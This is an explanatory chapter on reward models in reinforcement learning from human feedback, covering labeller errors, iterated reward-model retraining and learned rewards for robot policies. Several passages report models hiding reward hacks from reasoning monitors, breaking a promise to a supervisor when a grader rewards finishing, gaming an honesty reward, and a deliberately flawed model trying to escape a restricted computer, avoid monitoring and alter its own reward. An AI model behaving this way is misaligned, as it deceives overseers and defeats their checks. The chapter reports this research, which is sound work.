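Gao and colleagues assume in their curves that the labels are right, but in one of the earliest language-model experiments, the labels were a large part of the problem. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise, using 60,000 human choices and no supervised fine-tuning. The resulting policy mostly copied, repeating whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

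Labellers preferred the trained policy's copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. However, they preferred the output of a trivial program that copied the first three sentences to the trained policy's summaries in 55% and 60% of comparisons, respectively. This suggests that the labellers were rewarding something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

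The researchers offer two explanations for the trained policy's copying, and both may be partly right. One is about the starting policy, GPT-2. On 30 examples from each dataset, the researchers judged only 6 of GPT-2's own summaries accurate, but its summaries were accurate when it copied. The researchers had instructed the labellers to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. Because so few paraphrases were accurate, copying was the easiest way for a summary to win. After training, 26 of the policy's 30 summaries were accurate on one dataset and 29 of 30 on the other.

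Alternatively, labellers may have used copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy, since checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is true. The project collected labels continuously during training, which made quality control harder, and nobody noticed the habit in time. This would explain why labellers preferred copied sentences even to good human summaries.

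Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning cut the copying to 6% and 30%, but only 11 and 20 of the 30 summaries were accurate. The labellers preferred the copying policy to the one with supervised fine-tuning in 80% and 74% of comparisons. A better reward model would have matched their preference more closely, and an ensemble trained on the same labels would also have rewarded copying. To change the result, the researchers needed to give the labellers different instructions or check the labels differently.

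Correct labels can also do harm. In one run, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the reward, and the policy learned to write only the explicit text that labellers had rated lowest. A reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the KL penalty, which kept the writing fluent. The researchers suggest letting any labeller halt training, as Toyota lets workers stop a production line.

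### Errors that training hides

A developer can notice copied sentences by reading a few summaries, but an error is harder to notice when training also removes the signs of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for *reward hacks* was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns the reward without properly doing the task.

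According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning might therefore have thought that the penalty was working. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

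The model still earned the reward for a shortcut if it didn't write about it, so the penalty favoured shortcuts it left unmentioned. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, or using the monitors' output as a training signal. The aim is to keep the reasoning useful for spotting misbehaviour.

Training can also strengthen habits that merely accompany success. Suppose that half of a policy's answers are correct, and that 60% of the correct answers restate the question, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. If an update doubles the weight of correct answers, restatements rise from 50% to 53% of all answers, even if they do nothing to make an answer correct. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through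 a population. For a small update, the part of the change that comes from selection is

change in the average trait ≈ step size × covariance of the trait with the reward

One experiment used GRPO to train a model on school word problems for 20 steps while tracking features of its internal activity. The part of the network that computed these features was frozen, so their averages could change only if the policy's answers changed. A feature's correlation with reward at the start of training tended to predict whether its average would rise or fall, but not by how much.

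One habit that could spread this way is working out what earns a high score from the grader, which may be a reward model or a program. This habit can raise a policy's scores on many kinds of task, whereas exploiting a flaw in one grader raises them on only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressure toward such habits, and predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks.

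Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this happens, using checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The run aimed at capabilities and the checkpoints had no safety training. Behaviour on ordinary tasks can't settle the question, because a model that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards act alike whenever the two agree. The researchers therefore made them disagree:

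1. They wrote a collection of fictional articles, papers and textbooks in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the developers or users prefer the opposite.
2. They wrote a second collection with the preferences reversed.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on each collection.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each showed the behaviour.

Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have recognised a test. Højmark and colleagues' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the difference between the two copies the *grader gap*:

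grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it − rate when the grader rewards the opposite

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference between the two graders grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

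The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users or developers, but their response to other pairs of authorities changed little, so a general rise in obedience is an unlikely explanation. The strength of the trend varied between tests, though, and a single run can't show how common it is. To check the method, the researchers applied it to an open model that another group had deliberately trained to hack rewards. That model's grader gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

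This kind of error is hard to detect from rewards. The late checkpoint behaves honestly when it has learned that the grader rewards honesty, so it could pass an honesty test and still break promises under a different grader. Training it on more honesty tests might only teach it to recognize when honesty is rewarded.

### What later training can repair

Later training corrects a fault best when the fault is common enough to appear in the samples, the samples also include better alternatives, and the reward can detect the fault. In the customer-support model that Stoianov and colleagues trained, unsupported claims met all three conditions.

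Reinforcement learning is much worse at supplying a good behaviour that the starting policy lacks. In the formula for the best policy, an answer with zero probability under ρ keeps zero probability whatever its score, and one with a tiny probability may never appear during training. Some researchers have tried to correct this by training the reward model with a bonus for optimism about answers that nobody has compared. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that such a bonus can fail under a KL penalty. The bonus in these methods is the highest value that any policy could achieve, which works out as

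β · log Σ ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The sum weights each answer in proportion to ρ, so when scores start out similar, raising the score of a common answer increases the sum far more than raising the score of a rare one. The bonus therefore tends to encourage what the policy already does. Demonstrations of the missing behaviour, or prompts that bring it out, are a more direct remedy.

Some properties set early in training may survive the later stages. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seemed to come from pre-training and SFT together, and not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team declined to generalise this to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. A long reinforcement learning run can still change a model's behaviour considerably, as the o3 checkpoints show. A developer who finds a fault in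 a finished model therefore can't assume that the last stage caused it, and should test the earlier checkpoints too.

When a fault does come from reinforcement learning, correcting the reward may not be enough, because the policy's weights have already changed. Anthropic faced this in February 2026 while training the model Mythos Preview. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that the model had begun to write comments addressed to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none, and had found a way to exploit a reward for honesty by piling up warnings and qualifications. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing. This avoided having to train the behavior away, which might only have made it less visible.

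In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and reviewed them all. More than 10% had a problem, and human reviewers had dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms. To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments that had allowed reward hacks. In simulations, this model tried to escape from a restricted computer, avoid monitoring and alter its own reward. The production models did none of these things in the same tests.

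Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that the deliberately damaged model did no worse than the ordinary one on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it could be made to do such things when a prompt told it that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. An alignment test that never mentions a grader would not have revealed the fault.

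Released models have become less likely to cheat. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports findings that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than others to cheat on complex tasks. Before concluding from a low cheating rate that the problem is fixed, a developer should check the model's solutions as well as its reasoning, and run the same tasks with and without signs that a grader is present.

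## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts away from the answers that people compared. The most direct remedy is to have people judge some of the policy's newer answers and then train the reward model again. This turns the one-way pipeline into a loop:

1. The current policy writes two or more answers to each of a set of prompts.
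2. People choose the better answers.
3. The developers add these comparisons to the earlier ones and retrain the reward model.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model, and the loop starts again.

The loop works because reinforcement learning makes overrated answers common enough for judges to catch easily. In the earlier example, one answer in 100,000 contained an invented quotation before reinforcement learning and 18% did afterwards. A thousand pairs of answers from the starting policy would have a 2% chance of including an invented quotation, while the same number from the trained policy would include about 360. If the judges mark these down, the next reward model will probably do so too.

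Developers can run the loop on different schedules, which *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) calls offline, periodic and online. Periodic labelling is also called batched labelling.

| Schedule | Policy that writes the compared answers | Reward model while the policy trains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | The starting policy | Frozen |
| Batched | The starting policy, then the finished policy from each round | Frozen within each round |
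| Online | The current policy, throughout training | Updated repeatedly |

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the purest form of online labelling, in which the developer refits the reward model after every new comparison. Real systems update less often. Asghari and colleagues, for example, updated theirs after every 64 comparisons.

### A frozen reward model in Atari

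Ibarz and colleagues normally kept retraining the reward model while the agent played. To test the reward model on its own, they froze the one from their most successful run of each game and trained a new agent against it for 50 million steps.

The new agents used a fully trained reward model from the first step, but they did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward models were trained alongside them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. As training went on, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score plummeted, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model.

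A shortage of labels can't explain this, since the frozen reward models had already trained on the full set of 6,800. But those labels described an earlier agent's behavior, and a new agent can find a loophole that the earlier one never tried. When the agent and reward model train together, clips of the new behavior soon reach the annotator, who can rate them lower. In some of these joint runs, Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but they found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

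The other six games had no comparable collapse, so a frozen reward model doesn't always fail. The new agent also had a different history as well as a fixed reward, so the experiment changed two things at once. It still shows that a reward model good enough to train one agent can be unsafe to reuse on the next.

### Online and offline labels for text

Ziegler and colleagues compared the offline and online schedules using the same number of labels for each. In the offline runs, labellers judged only the original model's text. In the online runs, labellers also judged the current policy's text, and the researchers retrained the reward model from ρ 19 times after its initial training. Labellers then compared the finished policies.

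| Task | Labels for each policy | Comparisons won by the online policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheerful writing | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive writing | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, but its detailed results give 64%, which is the figure in the table.

Online labelling made almost no difference on the style tasks, and the researchers suggest this may be because those tasks needed so little data. The summarising policies also changed more in the kind of summary they produced, from GPT-2's loose paraphrases to whole copied sentences, so labels on GPT-2's own summaries were probably less useful for judging the later ones.

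The size of the benefit for summaries is uncertain. Each comparison covered 1,024 texts, which kept the sampling error to about three points, but training the same policy twice can give quite different results. On Reddit posts, for example, the policy trained with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained with 30,000. On news articles, the online policy also led by three points on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap could be mostly noise.

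They set the pace of labelling with a formula. Before PPO could begin its nth episode, the number of labels had to reach

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · [ 1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)² ]

where N₀ is the number collected before training and N is the final total. Halfway through the 2 million episodes, the labellers had to have supplied three quarters of the labels still due when training began. If they fell behind, training paused.

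This was hard to run because labelling, reward-model training and PPO all depended on one another. A bug in any of them broke the whole process, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it. Quality control suffered most, because by the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches was the right compromise. The developer collects labels on the original policy's outputs, trains the reward model, freezes it, fine-tunes the policy, and only then collects labels on the new policy's outputs. Staff have time to check each batch before anyone uses it, and engineers can work on one stage at a time.

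Working in batches takes more compute if each round retrains from scratch on all the data so far. Over eight rounds, the reward model processes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 batches, compared with 8 for a single pass at the end. That is manageable for a reward model, but retraining a large policy eight times takes more compute.

### Repeated rounds in large systems

Anthropic used a batched loop for an early assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls the method "iterated online" training, but the researchers trained a new model in each round instead of updating one continuously.

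They also tested whether newer answers help when the amount of data stays the same. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from models that had not been through reinforcement learning. They trained another on the same number, split evenly among answers from those models, answers an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from the reinforcement learning rounds. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the even mix. This is better evidence for retraining the reward model than Ziegler and colleagues' comparison of summaries, though it covers only helpfulness and one pair of runs.

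Answers from later rounds are also harder to judge, because they tend to be closer in quality as the policy improves. Anthropic's final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time on the first kind of answer, 70% on the second and 67% on the third.

Meta trained *Llama 2* in five rounds and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, using the latest chat model to write new answers. In the early rounds, it sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward, instead of using PPO. The third version, which trained only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds and reports that this fixed the problem, but it published no figures.

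*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly a reward model goes out of date. It describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared replies in conversations with recent versions, and the team retrained the reward model as each batch of comparisons arrived. The table shows how often four successive reward models predicted the annotators' choices in late 2024.

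| Latest batch in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was more than 70% accurate on batches it had trained on, but only 56% to 62% accurate on later ones, where guessing would score 50%. On data from annotators' own chats with the characters, accuracy on later batches was 50% to 55%. Users and prompts also changed over these months, so the drop isn't all due to the policy. Training on new batches barely reduced accuracy on old ones, which the team credits to consistent annotation guidelines.

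Regular retraining didn't prevent over-optimisation within a round. On user conversations, version 12's win rate over its predecessor, as scored by the reward model, was 70.7%, above the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from internal testers, it was 43.7%. In a seven-day trial with real users, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%, and the model had begun to overuse emoji. The problem showed up in a measure from outside the training loop, which is a good reason to keep such a measure. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, and engagement rose again in later versions.

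Fresh prompts helped, as did fresh labels. In another trial, the team trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on recent conversations and one on conversations with earlier versions. The policy trained on recent conversations scored 10.6% higher on the same engagement measure.

### What to carry over, and how often to retrain

A developer who repeats the loop has to decide which comparisons to keep and where the next policy should start. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the options over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges.

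Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Much of this advantage probably came from having more data, because a fixed-size sample drawn from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest batch alone.

Restarting the policy from its SFT checkpoint in every round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily fix a policy that over-optimised an earlier one. The penalty in these experiments was very weak (β = 0.0001), which made over-optimisation easy, so continuing from the last policy may be less risky with a stronger penalty.

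More frequent updates can also reduce the number of human choices needed. Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on each schedule, using a larger reward model to simulate the human choices. Their best online method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. Some of the reduction came from selecting better pairs of answers to compare. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the method selected the pair whose outcome was most uncertain according to 100 small networks attached to the reward model.

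Earlier online methods had tended to collapse after a certain number of batches. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number ε to the training signal for each answer:

signal = P(y beats y′) − ½ + ε

Adding ε makes the update slightly favour everything the policy samples, including an answer that is as likely to win as to lose, which would otherwise get a signal of zero. The researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. The same simulator supplied both the labels and the final evaluations, so the experiment can't show how well the method works with careless or biased people.

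### Retraining without new human labels

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, try to keep the reward model current without collecting new human judgments. They first collect comparisons, train a reward model and optimize a policy with PPO, as usual. They then retrain the reward model using samples from that policy, and train a new policy from the SFT checkpoint against the retrained reward model.

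They tested two ways of using the samples. The simpler one creates new comparisons. The policy writes ten answers to a prompt, and another network groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of them, its highest-scoring answer becomes the winner and a random answer from outside the group becomes the loser. The method skips prompts without such a group, which excludes many open-ended requests. The other method adds a term to the reward model's loss instead of creating comparisons. The term encourages the model to represent two answers to the same prompt by what they have in common, on the theory that their differences are mostly superficial.

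The researchers used LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, and compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Training method | Win rate, simulated judges | Win rate, human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Retrained with the shared-meaning term | 49.1% | 56.5% |
| Retrained with invented comparisons | 50.2% | 57.4% |

These gains are small. The test had 805 prompts, so a difference of 2.3 points with human judges could easily be chance, though the invented comparisons also beat PPO on two other sets of prompts. Only 59% of the invented comparisons matched the choices of a simulated annotator, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The winning responses were also longer on average (510 characters against 449), which could have taught the reward model to favour length.

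More seriously, agreement among a policy's answers isn't evidence that they are right. If the policy gives the same wrong date in seven answers out of ten, the method labels that date as the winner. The method can make a reward model more consistent on the new policy's answers, but it gives Lang and colleagues no way to discover that people dislike what the policy now does.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) follows a similar plan but takes its comparisons from successive versions of the policy. The reward model performed slightly worse when trained on these alone, without comparisons labelled by the original reward model.

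### What the loop cannot fix

New labels correct the reward model's mistakes about what the labellers prefer, but not the labellers' own mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels throughout training, but their summarising policy still learned to copy from the source text because the labellers rewarded copying. More rounds with the same labellers and instructions would probably have made the policy better at copying.

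Random disagreement among annotators harms a reward model much less than an error they share. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair agreed with unanimous verdicts 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% for one trained only on unanimous pairs, so the individual errors largely cancelled out. Combining many verdicts can't remove an error that every annotator makes, or fix a badly chosen goal. Meta's live trials can show that a reward model has stopped predicting engagement, but not whether more engagement is good for the people chatting.

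The loop also depends on the policy producing the behaviour that needs judging. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* notes that online sampling usually relies on the policy's randomness, which reinforcement learning tends to reduce. Anthropic partly compensated by collecting answers from several checkpoints and rounds at once. Meta found it had to raise Llama 2's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, to get the best answers from the model after reinforcement learning.

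Choosing informative pairs doesn't remove this limit. With 16 answers per prompt, as in Asghari and colleagues' method, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers would turn up for only about one prompt in 6,250. Some behaviours also appear only in response to particular kinds of prompt. If a policy invents quotations only when it drafts legal briefs, and no training prompt asks for a legal brief, the loop can run any number of rounds without anyone judging an invented quotation.

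## Robot policies: imitation, a learned reward, then reinforcement learning

Many robot policies now begin as models trained on pictures and text from the web. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and produces movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, and train it to imitate recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. This is behaviour cloning, the robotics version of SFT. Some developers now follow it with reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

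*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) represents robot movements as tokens so that a model that replies in text can express them. Its block-pushing robot moves along two axes, and each movement takes four tokens: a plus or minus sign and a number from 0 to 10 for each axis. A two-armed robot needs 70 tokens because the model predicts 14 numbers for each of the next five time steps. The policy gives every movement a probability, as a language model does for an answer, so the usual reinforcement learning formulas still apply.

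Many newer VLAs instead use *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a smooth movement. It suits continuous motion, but it doesn't readily give the probability of a movement, and PPO and GRPO need that probability to compute their clipped ratio.

### Why robots need the staged order

When a robot trained only by imitation makes a small error, it ends up in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, where its next error is likely to be larger. It is also unlikely to work faster or more reliably than the people it copies. Reinforcement learning can help with both problems, but it needs successes to learn from. As in the hardest Atari games, random actions almost never succeed at a task like folding a shirt, so the robot needs to learn by imitation first.

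Practice on a physical robot takes a lot of time, even for a competent policy. InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes were pieces of text. If each had been an attempt to fold a shirt with a limit of 200 seconds, one robot working without a break would have needed up to 593 days. Sharma, Sun and colleagues point out in *World-Gymnast* (2026) that physical attempts also take up operators' time, wear out hardware and raise safety concerns.

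Someone also has to score the robot's attempts. An Atari game displays a score, but no ordinary sensor can detect whether a shirt is neatly folded. Engineers can write a scoring rule, but Ghasemipour and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a policy, find that it satisfies the rule in an unintended way, and patch the rule. Even with a perfect rule, they may need special equipment to measure whether the robot has satisfied it.

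### A reward from the steps remaining

Ghasemipour and colleagues, working mainly at Google DeepMind, got a reward from the demonstrations. They fine-tuned PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to take an image and a goal and predict both the demonstrator's next movement and how many steps remained before the demonstrator reached the goal. Nobody has to label the number of steps, because the recording shows when the goal was reached.

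If d(o, g) is the expected number of steps from observation o to goal g, the reward for one step is

r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

If the prediction falls from 40 steps to 38, the robot earns 2 points. If the robot drops the peg it was about to insert and the prediction jumps from 10 to 60, it loses 50. The attempt counts as a success and ends when the predicted number of steps falls below a small threshold.

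Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to d at the start minus d at the end, so a slow success would earn as much as a fast one. The researchers therefore discount the reward by a factor of 0.9 per step. Over a long attempt, a robot that gets one step closer at every step earns about 10 points, and one that gets two steps closer earns about 20. This rewards the policy for becoming faster than the demonstrators.

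Before reinforcement learning, the researchers took two copies of the fine-tuned model, a frozen one to supply the reward and another to train as the policy. The copies can come from different checkpoints of the same SFT run. For the reward, they chose the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss on steps remaining. For the two-armed robot's policy, imitation loss was lowest after 5,000 to 10,000 updates, but that checkpoint rarely succeeded, so they kept training to between 100,000 and 300,000 updates. InstructGPT's SFT models had also improved long after they overfitted.

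The policy then learns with REINFORCE, an algorithm older and simpler than PPO. REINFORCE makes each movement more or less probable in proportion to the discounted reward that followed it. Training uses no separate value function, because subtracting the predicted number of steps remaining at the current position already serves much of the same purpose. It also uses no KL penalty. The researchers argue that the reward itself keeps the policy near situations that the demonstrators handled well, since those have low predicted step counts.

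On real robots, the imitation policies pushed one named block to another in 62% to 63% of attempts, which rose to 87% to 88% after practice. Each of the three practice runs took about 20 hours on three or four robots. One person watched all the robots, replaced fallen blocks and occasionally shuffled the blocks on the table, but did not score the attempts. The number of practice episodes was only about 3% of the number in the full demonstration dataset for this task. The imitation policies did about equally well whether trained on 20% or 80% of the demonstrations, so collecting more demonstrations had almost stopped helping.

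The pattern was similar in simulation. A policy trained on a tenth of the demonstrations succeeded 45% of the time. Training on eight times as many demonstrations raised this to 60%, while practice raised it to 75%, using roughly 850 attempts, judging by the size of the dataset.

Pre-training mattered for the reward as well as the policy. In another simulated experiment, the researchers kept the PaLI policy but took the reward from one of three networks: the standard PaLI model, a version whose vision and language parts had never been trained together, and a version that started from random weights. All three were trained on the same demonstrations to predict steps. PaLI gave the best results and the random-weight version the worst. With 20% of the demonstrations, the PaLI reward produced a better policy than the separately pre-trained version did with 80%.

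That pre-training may also explain why the reward worked on an unfamiliar object. The researchers replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which was not in the demonstrations and spins when pushed in the wrong place. In about eight hours on two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%, and the policy learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

The reward was still imperfect. In the simulated peg task, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the bottom of its socket, so the researchers added a small bonus from the simulator for true success. Success could also fall if training continued past its peak, which looks like the over-optimisation that Ibarz and colleagues saw with frozen reward models in Atari. The demonstrations for the peg task were all successful, so the model had no examples of situations that ended in failure.

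### Labelling actions as better or worse than expected

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its policy on the policy's own failures as well as its successes. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the policy, a VLA of the same name, and the training method, RECAP. The policy combines a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with an 860-million-parameter network that generates movements by flow matching. A separate value function, built on a 670-million-parameter Gemma 3 model, estimates how well an attempt is going.

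A person labels each finished attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step except the last, which gets 0 for a success and a large negative number for a failure. During a successful attempt, the correct value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. This resembles the Google DeepMind reward, but the value function also learns from failed attempts and from the policy's own behaviour.

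The value function lets RECAP judge individual actions, although people judge only whole attempts. It compares the situation now with the one N steps later:

A = rewards over the next N steps + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

In task-specific training, N is 50. Suppose the value function predicts −400 now and −330 after 50 steps. The advantage is then −50 − 330 + 400 = +20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the second prediction is −380 instead, the advantage is −30.

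Flow matching makes PPO's clipped ratio hard to calculate, so RECAP turns each advantage into a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and adds it to the policy's input. The policy trains by imitation on all the data, good and bad, and learns which actions go with which label. When the robot is working, the label is always "Advantage: positive".

Bayes' rule shows why this improves the policy. If I means that an action has the positive label, then

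π(a | o, I) = π(a | o) · P(I | o, a) / P(I | o)

Suppose the robot picks up a shirt by the hem 30% of the time and by the sleeve 70% of the time. If 80% of the hem grasps and 20% of the sleeve grasps have positive labels, then 38% of all grasps have positive labels (0.24 + 0.14). When asked for a positive action, the policy then grasps the hem 0.24/0.38, or 63%, of the time.

This method also limits the damage from a bad value function. P(I | o, a) can't exceed 1, so if 40% of the actions in a situation have positive labels, no action can become more than 2.5 times as common, however badly the value function overrates it. Choosing the best of n answers has a similar cap. RECAP's cap applies only to the distribution the policy is learning, so it doesn't limit what the network does in unfamiliar situations. Developers can also push the policy further towards positive actions while the robot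 is running, but Amin and colleagues found that pushing too hard could produce overly aggressive movements.

They usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new attempts had positive labels. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, they lowered that share to about 10% so that the policy would learn mainly from the fastest progress.

Training began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The team trained the value function first, so the policy never learned from the estimates of an untrained value function. They then fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations of the target task, had it attempt the task, and retrained both networks on all the data collected for that task. In some attempts an operator took over to correct a mistake, and the team labelled every correction as positive, assuming that the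 operator was right.

After each round of practice, both networks restarted from their pre-trained checkpoints because this helped prevent drift. Wolf and colleagues had also found it safest to restart the policy.

The table compares the final policies with the versions fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability.

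| Task | Practice attempts | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Throughput up about 50% |
| Many kinds of laundry | 450, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | 414, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Cardboard boxes | 600, plus 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, after a fall in the first round |

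The success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the team tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Hundreds of attempts were enough because the starting policy could already do much of each task.

The team also trained other policies for T-shirts and shorts on the data that RECAP had collected. One used a version of PPO, and another used weighted imitation, which gives more weight to actions with higher advantages. Both fell well short of RECAP's throughput. PPO normally requires new data every few updates, which the team couldn't collect on robots, so it needed very small updates to remain stable. The result is evidence against using PPO on a fixed batch of robot data, but it doesn't show how PPO would perform with fresh attempts.

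The team also tried to remove one specific fault, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of practice, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. In the main text, Amin and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning alone, without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is uncertain whether practice alone would have fixed the fault.

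### Scoring progress with a separate model

RECAP needs a person to label every attempt. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the need for this labeling by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model from Alibaba, to score images of a robot at work. They made three scorers. One estimates progress from 0 to 1, another detects whether the task is complete, and a third picks which of two images is closer to the goal.

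The training data came from 24 sources, including real robots, simulators and videos of people handling objects. The researchers took 11 evenly spaced images from each recording and labelled them in order from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. These labels are accurate only if progress is steady. If someone spends half the recording lining up a lid and then closes it in a second, the image just before the lid closes gets a label close to 1.

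Fine-tuning reduced the progress scorer's average error on such labels from 0.378 to 0.302. That is still large, since a scorer that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of 0.27 if the test images were spread evenly over the 11 labels. The scores were more useful for ranking. On simulated attempts by the starting policy, the scorer ranked 80% of pairs correctly, judged by the simulator's own signals. Reinforcement learning can use a correct ranking even when the absolute scores are wrong.

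The researchers used the frozen scorers as rewards for PPO in a simulator. The policy was π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, fine-tuned on demonstrations. Each progress score took about a third of a second, so the program computed a new score every 10 steps and reused it in between. The comparison scorer took about seven seconds, mostly because it wrote out its reasoning.

| Reward | Success rate |
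| --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-VL progress score, without fine-tuning | 54.4% |
| Fine-tuned progress score | 58.9% |
| Sum of the three fine-tuned scores | 55.3% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Training with the fine-tuned progress score as the reward improved the policy by 3.3 points, about one standard deviation across repeated evaluations of the same policy. The researchers trained only one policy for each reward, so another training run might have changed the ranking. Even training with the simulator's own reward added only about five points, which made it hard to distinguish good scorers from bad ones.

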